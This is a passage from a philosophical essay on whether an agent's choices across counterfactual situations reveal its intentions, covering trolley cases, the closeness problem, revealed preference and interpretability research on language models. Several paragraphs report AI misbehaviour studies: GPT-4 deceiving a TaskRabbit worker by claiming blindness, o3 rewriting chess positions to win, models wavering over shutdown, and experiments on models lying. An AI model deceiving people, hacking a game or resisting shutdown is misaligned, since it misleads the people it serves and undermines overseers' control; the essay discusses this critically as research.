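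Kamm also uses Bratman's account of what intentions do to argue that Hank need not look for ways to hit the man, try again if the first way fails, or avoid plans that conflict with hitting him. If the trolley would jump over the man unless Hank gave it an extra push, he could consistently refuse to push it. He could also throw the switch and then run to pull the man off the track, knowing that the five would be no worse off than if he had done nothing.

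Liao's guest with the nuts is a counterexample to the first two arguments, because the guest neither looks for ways to kill nor tries again. The argument about rescue is stronger, since people seldom try to prevent what they are trying to bring about. But it applies only if Hank is willing to rescue the man, and most descriptions of the loop don't include that detail.

If Kamm is right about Hank, the loop case is evidence against the removal version. Liao's view seems more plausible, and it implies that the guarantee version fails, because describing the trolley's route more fully changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

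### Civilians who only have to look dead

One of the two bomber pilots from the debate over double effect kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Jonathan Bennett noticed that this pilot only needs the civilians to *look* dead until the government surrenders. McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the plan would work just as well if they were hiding in deep shelters and the government didn't know. The pilot could therefore say that he intends them to look dead and merely foresees that they will die. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the harm is so close to what the agent intends that it seems absurd to treat it as a side effect.

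Both versions of the test give whichever answer the causal model builds in. We could draw the model in two ways:

- The bombs kill the civilians, and their deaths make them look dead. If they were going to die anyway, the government would surrender without a raid. If the bombs weren't going to kill them, they would look alive and the raid would be pointless. Both versions imply that the pilot intends the deaths.
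- The bombs cause the deaths and the appearance separately. Guaranteeing the deaths would then leave the government unmoved, and removing them would leave the plan intact. Both versions imply that the deaths are a side effect.

The first model is more realistic, since bombed civilians usually look dead because they are dead. But Bennett's thought experiment removes the deaths and keeps the appearance, as happens in the second model.

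Perhaps killing the civilians and making them look dead are the same effect under two descriptions. McMahan answers that people can intend something under one description but not another. A pilot who doesn't know his cousins are in the city intends to bomb the civilians but not his cousins. The philosopher Philippa Foot suggested instead treating a harm as intended when it is close enough to what the agent strictly intends.

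McMahan tests this suggestion with a woman whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. He finds it plausible that she foresees the attacker's death but intends only to stop him. But stopping him with a flame-thrower is about as close to killing him as making civilians look dead is to killing them. So if closeness makes the pilot's killing intentional, it seems to make hers intentional too.

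Masek (2010), in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, defends a stricter definition. An agent intends an effect only if it is the agent's end, or the agent believes it is part of the causal sequence leading to that end. Whether the pilot intends the deaths then depends on his beliefs, which is sensible, but we still have to decide whether he thinks of the deaths as part of that sequence or as something that happens alongside it.

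Warren Quinn gave up trying to show that the pilot intends the harm. He proposed instead that an action needs a stronger justification when the agent deliberately involves people in a plan and their involvement harms them. The pilot's action meets Quinn's condition because he certainly intends his bombs to hit the civilians. The test can confirm that intention, since the pilot would have no reason to fly if nobody were going to be under the bombs.

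McMahan thinks Quinn's proposal covers too much. Suppose someone asks a rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, and lightning kills him. The request deliberately involved the uncle in a plan that led to his death, but it was innocent. Quinn could exclude this case by requiring that the act would violate the person's rights whatever the intention. But that would also exclude the case of a nephew who wants to inherit and sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will kill him. The risk is still one in a million, and no right protects the uncle from such a request, yet the nephew's intention seems to make it wrong.

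The same problem matters to psychologists. In many studies, most people approve of switching a trolley onto a side track but not of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some researchers think this is because people unconsciously apply the doctrine of double effect. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, points out that the person pushing would be delighted if the man stopped the trolley and walked away unhurt. So on a natural understanding of intention, the harm is only foreseen in both cases, and the doctrine can't explain why people judge them differently. Fitzpatrick compares closeness, strict intention and Quinn's proposal, and argues that Quinn's best fits the data on moral judgments.

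Markoč defends the test with an example of three pilots. One intends to kill the civilians in order to win the war, another intends to use them without harming them, and a third intends to bomb them and doesn't care whether they survive. If the war ended and every civilian turned out to be alive, only the first pilot's plan would have failed. The test therefore distinguishes the first pilot from the other two, though they may be just as wicked.

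Markoč admits that this reply has a drawback. It assumes that people intend something only if it attracts them for reasons beyond its usefulness. On that view, a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy need not intend to damage the patient's organs, even if the damage is how the treatment kills the cancer. Most people would say that the doctor intends the damage as a means, and would say the same of a surgeon who amputates a leg.

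A court can often avoid this question, because the pilot is nearly certain that the civilians will die, and Ashton's definition of oblique intent covers near-certain side effects. For direct intent, the closeness problem weakens the guarantee and removal versions of the test equally, since neither gives an observer a way to choose between the two models.

### Climbers and animals that prefer to earn it

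A climber is about to set off up a mountain when someone offers her a helicopter ride to the summit. She refuses and starts walking. Suppose she values reaching the summit on foot at 10, arriving by helicopter at 2, and the effort of the climb at −3.

The guarantee version compares the climb, worth 7, with the ride, worth 2. She climbs even though the ride would be sure to get her to the summit, so this version implies that she isn't climbing to reach the summit. But if a storm had closed the last hundred metres, the climb would have been worth −3 and she would have stayed at home. The removal version therefore correctly implies that she is climbing to reach the summit.

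We have described her goal badly, because she wants to reach the summit *on foot*. Nobody can guarantee that unless she climbs, so the guarantee version of the test no longer applies. We could instead guarantee a sense of achievement, as we did with the thrill that Bob got from striking a match, but a false memory of the climb would not satisfy a climber who wants to have climbed the mountain.

People often want to bring something about themselves. Duff makes a related point about success in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. Pearl Hyam, the defendant in a well-known English murder case, set fire to another woman's house. If her fire had gone out and lightning had burned the house down, she would not have succeeded in setting fire to it. Many people who want a house burned would be just as satisfied with the lightning, but the climber would not be satisfied if something else brought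 about the outcome.

Some animals behave rather like the climber, working for food they could get without working. Psychologists call this *contrafreeloading*. In 1963, Glen Jensen let 200 rats choose between pellets in a dish and pellets they had to earn by pressing a bar. Many earned some of their food even though the dish was full, and rats that had earned more pellets during training were more inclined to do so. Allen Neuringer reported in 1969 that pigeons would peck a disc for grain when a cup of the same grain was available in the chamber.

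The preference isn't universal. Most of Hothersall and colleagues' rats didn't share it, and when Mikel Delgado and colleagues offered pet cats a food puzzle and an open tray in 2021, the cats ate more from the tray.

If a rat presses the lever while free food is available, the guarantee version implies that it isn't pressing for food. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the rat presses. It might be acting out of habit, as Jensen's finding about training suggests. Ian Inglis and colleagues proposed in a 1997 review that animals work partly to learn about food sources they may need later. If so, the guarantee version is right, because the rat has enough food and is pressing for information.

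The rat resembles the climber only if it values earned food more than free food. An experimenter could start to test this by disconnecting the lever and leaving the dish full. If the rat soon stopped pressing, it had been pressing for something the lever produced, but this alone wouldn't show whether that was food or information. The climber is the clearer counterexample to the guarantee version, and neither case is a counterexample to the removal version.

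### Would the action have failed?

Duff's *test of failure*, which Ashton and Franklin borrowed for model-free programs, is whether the agent would count the action as a failure if the expected effect didn't occur. Hyam set fire to a house to frighten its owner into leaving town. She realised that people might die, but her plan would not have failed if they had all escaped, so she didn't act in order to kill them. In the next chapter of the book, *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, Duff applies the same reasoning to a terrorist who bombs a building to damage property. She may be as sure that people will die as someone who wants to kill them, but the bombing won't have failed if nobody dies.

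One objection is that an action can succeed even when the agent's intended means fails. Suppose a man writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow, and Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The letter seems to have succeeded without deceiving her, so the test appears to imply that he never intended to deceive her. Duff replies that we must apply the test using what the agent believed when he acted. The man thought he would get nothing unless he deceived Pat, so from his point of view the letter would fail if it didn't deceive her.

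Duff also expects an agent to switch to another action if it would achieve the desired result much more efficiently. The climber seems to break this rule when she refuses the helicopter. Duff answers such cases by describing the goal more fully. A gunman who shoots from 200 yards, though he would be more likely to hit from closer range, may want both to kill his victim and to avoid being caught. Likewise, the climber wants to reach the summit by climbing. The test of failure is easy to apply to her, since she would count the day as a failure if she didn't reach the top, and the test doesn't require imagining another way up.

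Duff's test of failure handles Kamm's party less well. If no one helps to clean up, the host will wish she had never given the party. She might call it a failure, or a great success followed by a horrible morning. Only the second answer gives the right verdict, and to know that she should give it, she must already distinguish what the party was for from what made it worth having. Unless the agent can draw that distinction, the case is a problem for Duff's test in much the same way as it is for the removal version.

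But Duff's test can give different results for agents who get the same result on both versions of the counterfactual test. Duff describes a teacher who would like to see Pat hurt, but who fails her essay simply because it deserves to fail. Pat's distress is a welcome side effect. Suppose the teacher assigns a value of 5 to a fair grade, 2 to Pat's distress, and −1 to the unpleasantness of failing a student. Failing her is then worth 6 to him, and giving her an undeserved pass is worth 0.

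If the grade weren't going to upset her, failing her would still be worth 4, and he would still do it. If she were going to be just as upset anyway, an undeserved pass would be worth only 2, so he would still fail her. Guaranteeing the grade as well doesn't make her distress intended, because guaranteeing the grade alone would be enough to change his choice. If a colleague were going to fail the essay, he would leave it to the colleague. Both versions of the test correctly imply that he isn't trying to hurt her.

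A second teacher could have exactly the same preferences. The essay deserves to fail, and she would fail it for that reason if she had no other. But this time she fails it to hurt Pat, much as Liao's guest passes the nuts when good manners would have been reason enough. Because her preferences are the same, both versions of the test give the same result as before and wrongly imply that she isn't trying to hurt Pat. If the grade didn't hurt Pat, only the second teacher would feel that she had failed, even though both teachers would make the same choice in every situation we could put to them.

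## Whether choices alone can settle what an agent intends

If the two teachers who fail Pat's essay could intend different things and still make the same choices in every possible situation, an observer could run every conceivable experiment on an agent's choices and still not know what it intends. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly in relation to people and imaginary machines, and several of their objections now apply to real programs.

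### One action, many combinations of belief and desire

Alice takes an umbrella to work. Perhaps she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Or she thinks it will be sunny and wants some shade, or she expects to see the friend who lent it to her and wants to give it back. In 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each used this kind of point against behaviourism, the view that having a belief or desire is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Applied to intention, the argument is:

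1. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want, and what a desire leads them to do depends on what they believe.
2. So any action fits many combinations of belief and desire.
3. Different combinations can involve different intentions.
4. So the action doesn't settle what the agent intends.

Economists have the same problem with revealed preference, an idea that Paul Samuelson introduced in the 1930s. On this view, a shopper who buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money reveals that she prefers apples. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Shakespeare's Romeo could have lived with Juliet, but he kills himself because he thinks she is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her.

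Amartya Sen (1993) showed that offering someone an extra option can change what they believe. In his example, a man would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he goes home. He likes tea as much as before, but the offer has taught him something about the acquaintance. Telling an agent that an outcome is guaranteed can also change what it believes, and this may have happened when GPT-4 refused to translate the text about explosives.

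The best reply to Chisholm and Geach is that the counterfactual test compares an agent's choices across several situations instead of relying on a single action. If Alice leaves the umbrella at home when she hears that her friend is away, whatever the weather, she was taking it to return it. Each new situation rules out some of the combinations of beliefs and desires that fitted the earlier ones.

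### How far varying the situation narrows the field

An agent's choices in new situations rule out far fewer possible intentions if the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

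Here are two pairs that fit everything Alice does with her plants:

- She values their growth at 10 and the effort of watering at −1, and she picks the option with the *highest* total.
- She values their growth at −10 and the effort of watering at 1, and she picks the option with the *lowest* total.

The first Alice chooses the option with the highest value, while the second reverses the sign of every value and chooses the lowest. Both water their plants, the first because 9 is more than 0 and the second because −9 is less than 0. If a neighbour is going to water the plants anyway, both leave them alone, the first because 10 is more than 9 and the second because −10 is less than −9. Reversing both the values and the rule for choosing never changes a choice, so no experiment can distinguish the two Alices.

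Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler theory, as scientists often do when theories fit the evidence equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and reversing two signs adds almost nothing to that length. Some of the simplest pairs are also absurd, such as one in which Alice wants nothing and follows a fixed list of instructions. A realistic description of a person would be much longer, because it would have to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

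Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants. Ward and colleagues' theorem relies on a very strong one, that the agent makes the best choice under every intervention. If an agent is optimal, we can observe its policy in a wide enough range of environments and work out its utilities except for their scale and zero point, which don't affect its choices.

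That Alice wants her plants dead isn't a serious alternative explanation, because it is odd to call something a desire for them to die if it reliably leads her to keep them alive. Ordinary weakness of will is a harder problem. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) gives the example of people who smoke for pleasure, who would quit if cigarettes stopped being pleasant but not if they stopped damaging the lungs. One such smoker might care more about pleasure than about health, while another might care more about health but give in every time. Their smoking doesn't show which is which, but both smoke for pleasure. So we can often tell what an action is for, which is all the test is meant to identify, without knowing how the agent ranks everything it cares about.

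Even a perfectly rational agent can leave an observer guessing about situations that nobody has tried. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different models of the disease fit all the existing data:

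| Patients with a good result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

The AI has so far recommended B, which both models predict. For patients on the second drug, it will recommend B if it has learned one model and A if it has learned the other. The data imply that the AI rates B somewhere between 40 percentage points worse than A and 80 points better. Without any data, the difference could be up to 100 points either way. An observer could find out which model the AI has learned by giving it some of the new patients. This kind of test is harder when the untried situation is dangerous, such as a real opportunity to escape human control.

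### Having a reason and acting on it

Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. The second teacher knew that Pat's essay deserved to fail, but that wasn't why she failed it. Davidson thought that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. This suggests an argument against the test:

1. An agent can have two reasons, each of them sufficient, and act on only one.
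2. The one it acts on is the one that causes the action.
3. Its choices in other situations show how strong its reasons are, but not which of them was the cause this time.
4. So its choices don't settle what it was acting for.

This argument seems right as far as it goes. The best reply is that the difference often doesn't matter. Both teachers will treat Pat the same way tomorrow, so someone who only wants to predict what they will do can ignore the difference, though it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to blame them.

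Davidson also realised that an action isn't intentional just because the agent's desires and beliefs caused it. In an example he published in 1973, a climber is holding another man on a rope. It occurs to the climber that loosening his grip would rid him of the weight and the danger, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Louis's accidental killing of his uncle is another example.

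The behavioural version of the test gets the climber wrong. If he had known that rescuers were about to take the weight, the thought wouldn't have frightened him, and he would have held on. Guaranteeing the outcome changes what he does, so the test implies that he let go to get rid of the weight. The subjective version avoids this mistake only because it applies to decisions, so an observer must already know that the climber's hand slipped.

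An observer can often check whether an agent is controlling what happens. Someone who is letting go of a rope on purpose will shake it free if it catches on his glove, but someone whose grip has failed will not. Deviant causal chains usually lack this kind of control, which James and Tolman were looking for when they put obstacles in an agent's way.

Compagno would set such cases aside. On this view, we understand an action through general knowledge of why people do that sort of thing, and a model that tries to fit every freak event will make worse predictions. That is good advice for predicting what climbers do, but a court that has to decide how this particular man died can't follow it.

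### Knowing an intention without observing it

Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing, and why, without watching themselves. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought.

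The objection to the test is that it produces only a detective's list. If acting with an intention requires the shopper's kind of knowledge, and a system could behave the right way without it, then the right behaviour doesn't prove that the system acts with an intention.

Anscombe thought that if we say what a man is actually doing, we have a good chance of saying something true about his intentions. She was also happy to say that a cat is stalking a bird, although the cat can't tell anyone what it is doing. So she didn't think that intentions were hidden from observers, or that only creatures that can report their intentions have them. She leaves open whether something with no view of its own actions could have intentions.

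There is some evidence that language models have access to their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Transformer Circuits Thread), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model. The model sometimes detected the concept and named it correctly. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, describes other research in which models seemed to use internal information, not just facts from their training, to predict their behavior in hypothetical situations.

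A model's ability to detect an inserted concept is impressive, but the model is finding out about a state it is in, whereas Alice decides to water her plants rather than finding out that she will. A closer match to Alice would be a model that announces a plan, accidentally departs from it, and then corrects what it did rather than what it said.

### The machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation up to a certain length, such as an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It would seem as intelligent as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

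We could build the same kind of machine to pass the counterfactual test. Its table would list what an agent who wants healthy plants would do in every situation, including those where a neighbour waters them or somebody replaces them with plastic ones. This gives a short argument:

1. The machine would make every choice that an agent with the intention would make.
2. It intends nothing, because all it does is look things up.
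3. So making those choices isn't enough for having the intention.

The Alice who wants nothing and follows a list of instructions is such a machine. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such a machine either, because an agent can have a model of the world in its policy without using that model to plan.

Block accepted that his machine could not be built in practice. If a situation can vary in just 100 yes-or-no ways, the table needs more than 10³⁰ rows, so a real system that copes with a wide range of situations must be doing something cleverer. But Block was arguing about what intelligence is, and for that purpose the machine only has to make sense in principle.

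The objection succeeds against anyone who defines intention by choices alone, but it only slightly weakens the test as evidence. It suggests testing the agent in many unfamiliar situations, because a table that covers six situations is easy to build, and a language model that has read about a well-known experiment may already have something close to one.

### The actor and the part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. It never had a particular object in mind, although a person playing the game would have.

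Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model with an accomplished actor who can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising. The gangster is willing to kneecap his rivals, but we can't infer from this what the actor wants or what he will do when he gets home. If a model in an experiment is also playing a part, and the part's intentions need not be the model's own, then the experiment doesn't show what the model intends.

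They think that researchers studying scheming have often ignored this possibility, along with several more ordinary explanations. For example, a researcher suggested using the website TaskRabbit and did the browsing in the famous case where GPT-4 got a worker there to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be blind. In another study, models played chess against a strong program, and the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it may just have been playing badly.

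The criticism is fair, but it applies to some results more than others. In the same chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking. They also point out that researchers often describe conflicting instructions in the most menacing way. A model that has to choose between finishing its task and shutting down will waver, and so might a model told to recommend one dessert that then learns another is better, but only the shutdown result makes the news.

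The ape-language researchers had a similar problem. The chimpanzee Nim once produced a string of 16 signs, nearly all of them requests for an orange. Nim may have been making signs more or less at random until the fruit arrived, rather than using grammar as the researchers hoped. Heyes and Dickinson addressed this kind of doubt by changing what an animal's actions lead to, and the same approach works here. If a model is only playing a part, its behaviour should depend on the story. An observer can change the names, the setting and the character, or drop the story, and see whether the model still responds to the same outcome in the same way.

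Whether a chatbot is only playing a part may matter less than it seems. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do real harm if it can send emails or use other tools. An actor also has intentions outside the role, whereas most chatbots play roughly the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, and there may be nobody behind the assistant who intends anything else. If so, we can say at most what the model intends *in that role*, which is also what its users need to know.

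### Why some philosophers think that behaviour is enough

Daniel Dennett would have rejected the question of what lies behind the pattern of behaviour. On his view, we take the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict what it will do by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, because that is all it takes to have them. He thought they were real patterns in behaviour, not useful fictions, and that someone who described the same system only in terms of its atoms would miss them. If two sets of beliefs and desires predicted the system's behaviour equally well, Dennett would say there was no further fact about which was correct.

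Dispositionalists hold that to believe or intend something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. Ward classes the counterfactual definition of intention as dispositionalist. But many dispositionalists also count dispositions to think and feel. They can agree that the two teachers differ, because only the second would be disappointed to learn that Pat didn't mind.

Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires would best explain what we observe about it. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, follows David Chalmers in dividing interpretationists by what they count as an observation. Some count only behaviour, while others count any physical fact, which for an AI system could include its internal computations. Davidson is usually placed in the first group, even though his point about reasons is a problem for the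 test. He thought we can interpret people only if we assume they are mostly right and mostly rational. This principle of charity is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

Representationalists disagree with all of these views. They think that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role, so an observer who looks only at behaviour misses what makes it a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. That seems sensible while the dispute is unresolved, which may be for some time. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace arguments about what these models can do to much older disagreements about language and thought.

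Dennett's view is attractive if we only want to predict what a system will do next, but it is less convincing about the teachers. Most people would say that one of them was trying to hurt Pat and the other wasn't, even if nobody could ever tell the two apart by what they did.

### What internal evidence could add

Researchers can look inside a language model in far more detail than they can look inside a person, and Thormann argues that they sometimes have to do so to tell what the model intends. Suppose a model has picked up the mistaken belief, common on the internet, that there is a seahorse emoji. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as proof. The user believes it, and the model may have learned to cite sources because people like answers they find convincing. Some behavioural definitions would count this as deception, but the model has only passed on its own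 mistake.

Thormann proposes looking for simplified versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires. They must meet two conditions:

- Together, they work to cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also exist *because* they do this, either by design or because training favoured them.
- They can vary separately, so that the same g-belief leads to different behaviour when it is combined with a different g-desire, and the same g-desire leads to different behaviour when it is combined with a different g-belief.

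A thermostat meets the definition because its reading and its target can change independently. An animal's alarm call fails if it always triggers the same escape, because the information "there is a predator" is then not separate from the instruction "run". The definition also rules out the interpretation that Alice wants her plants dead, because that supposed desire makes them grow. Block's machine would probably fail too, because nothing in its table is a belief that could combine with a different desire.

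On Thormann's account, a system deceives strategically only if it g-desires that someone come to believe something false and g-believes that its behaviour will cause this. Thormann suggests checking whether a model represents how its answer will affect the listener's beliefs, and whether disrupting that representation makes the model worse at deceiving. This resembles the removal version of the test, except that the experimenter changes something inside the model instead of in its surroundings.

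Some experiments already come close. One group of researchers told models to lie, then replaced part of their internal activity with activity from a run in which they had to be honest, and the models answered honestly. This shows that the replaced activity was needed for lying. Thormann points out that it doesn't show whether the models were lying in order to make anyone believe something.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about goals. They gave a coding model a list of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and found 122 components that carry information about which task comes next. When they copied the output of these components into a separate run of the model, it could describe the coming task in words. These descriptions were right at least 90% of the time three words or symbols before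 the code for the task began. When they copied the same output into a program in a different language, the model performed the task in that language in up to 96% of cases.

Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps working out its goal afresh, by rereading its instructions and comparing them with the code it has written so far, rather than retaining it. When they changed what a larger set of 250 components read in the task list, the model switched to a different task about 94% of the time. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a theory requires one state to stay active until the job is finished or allows an agent to look up its goal whenever it needs it, as people do with a shopping list.

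A larger limitation is that these results show what the model is about to do but not why, which is what the counterfactual test is meant to establish. A representation of "check for palindromes" would be much the same in a model whose goal is to help the user and in one whose goal is a high score. Models of this size also don't reliably find ways around obstacles, an ability that has long been treated as a sign of purpose.

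In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses five features of human intentions. They direct behaviour, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, feed into further planning, and involve commitment. He compares them with what researchers have found inside language models. In one case, Anthropic's Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude started the second line, a representation of "rabbit" was active, and it influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

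Williams thinks the rabbit looks a good deal like a plan, but that the representations he examined are least like intentions when it comes to commitment, Bratman's idea that an intention persists and rules out conflicting plans. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a similar doubt about training by reward, since choosing the option with the best expected result may not commit a chatbot to any particular outcome. The counterfactual test can't settle whether an agent is committed, because it only tests for the purpose an agent is acting on now, which the agent may soon abandon.

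Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside a model are too fragile, and that researchers should base their interpretations on behaviour. Smith and colleagues give a practical reason to agree, at least in part. Testing an internal deception detector requires examples already known to be deceptive. To identify those, researchers have to decide what the model believed and intended, usually by seeing how it behaves in slightly different situations. Smith and colleagues warn that for current models there may not always be a definite answer about what the model believed or intended.

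So internal evidence can't replace the counterfactual test, but it could help where the test is inconclusive. Suppose a model, like the teachers, has two reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. If researchers knew from other experiments how the model represents each reason, they could suppress one at a time while it acts and see whether the action stops. This still isn't quite enough, because the second reason might start to drive the action when they suppress the first. Sen Sharma and colleagues saw something similar when they cut their 122 components off from the instructions and the model performed almost as well as before, apparently by using other components.

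### What a positive verdict supports

If a system passes the test in many situations, with proper controls, and we have ruled out that it was playing a part in a story, we can say what it was acting to bring about, at least in the sense that matters for predicting it. The test alone does not show that the system is a person, that we can blame it, or that we owe it something.

Ward, who also led the work on the counterfactual definition, treats agency as one of three conditions for being a person. A system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The other two conditions are understanding that others have minds and being self-aware. Self-awareness includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals and change them, and Ward knew of no research that had tested this in AI systems. Ward considers all three conditions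 necessary but possibly not sufficient, because having a body and a lasting identity may also matter.

A single positive result, like GPT-4's with the banana, is weak evidence even for agency. An agent in the full sense would respond to what matters for its goals and ignore what doesn't, in situations its developers never thought of.

Blame requires more than a purpose. We don't usually blame a small child who breaks a vase to see what happens, because we also consider whether she understood that it was wrong and could have acted on that understanding. Moral status is a separate question of whether things can go well or badly *for* the system. A thermostat has g-desires, but Thormann doesn't think it has a mind, and opening a window doesn't wrong it. A newborn baby matters a great deal, even though it would fail most versions of the counterfactual test.

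The law could adopt a measure of purpose without settling these questions. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence. The average would determine how closely people must supervise the system. A program that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight might score about 3, so a lawyer would have to approve its important clauses. The score measures how organised a system's pursuit of goals is, but not which goals it pursues, so it couldn't replace the counterfactual test. Chiappetta and Mahari say the system itself would not be liable for anything. They worry that as systems act more independently, it becomes harder to show that any human was at fault.

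Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) describe AI programs as risky agents *without* intentions. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company might escape liability by having a program do what would be illegal for an employee to do on purpose. Instead of asking what the programs intended, they recommend holding the people and companies that build and use them to objective standards, such as taking reasonable care to prevent harm. Such standards already apply in many areas of law where courts can't, or don't want to, determine what someone was thinking. If a chatbot ruined someone's reputation with a false story, the victim would need to show that the company had been careless, not that the chatbot had intended to do it.
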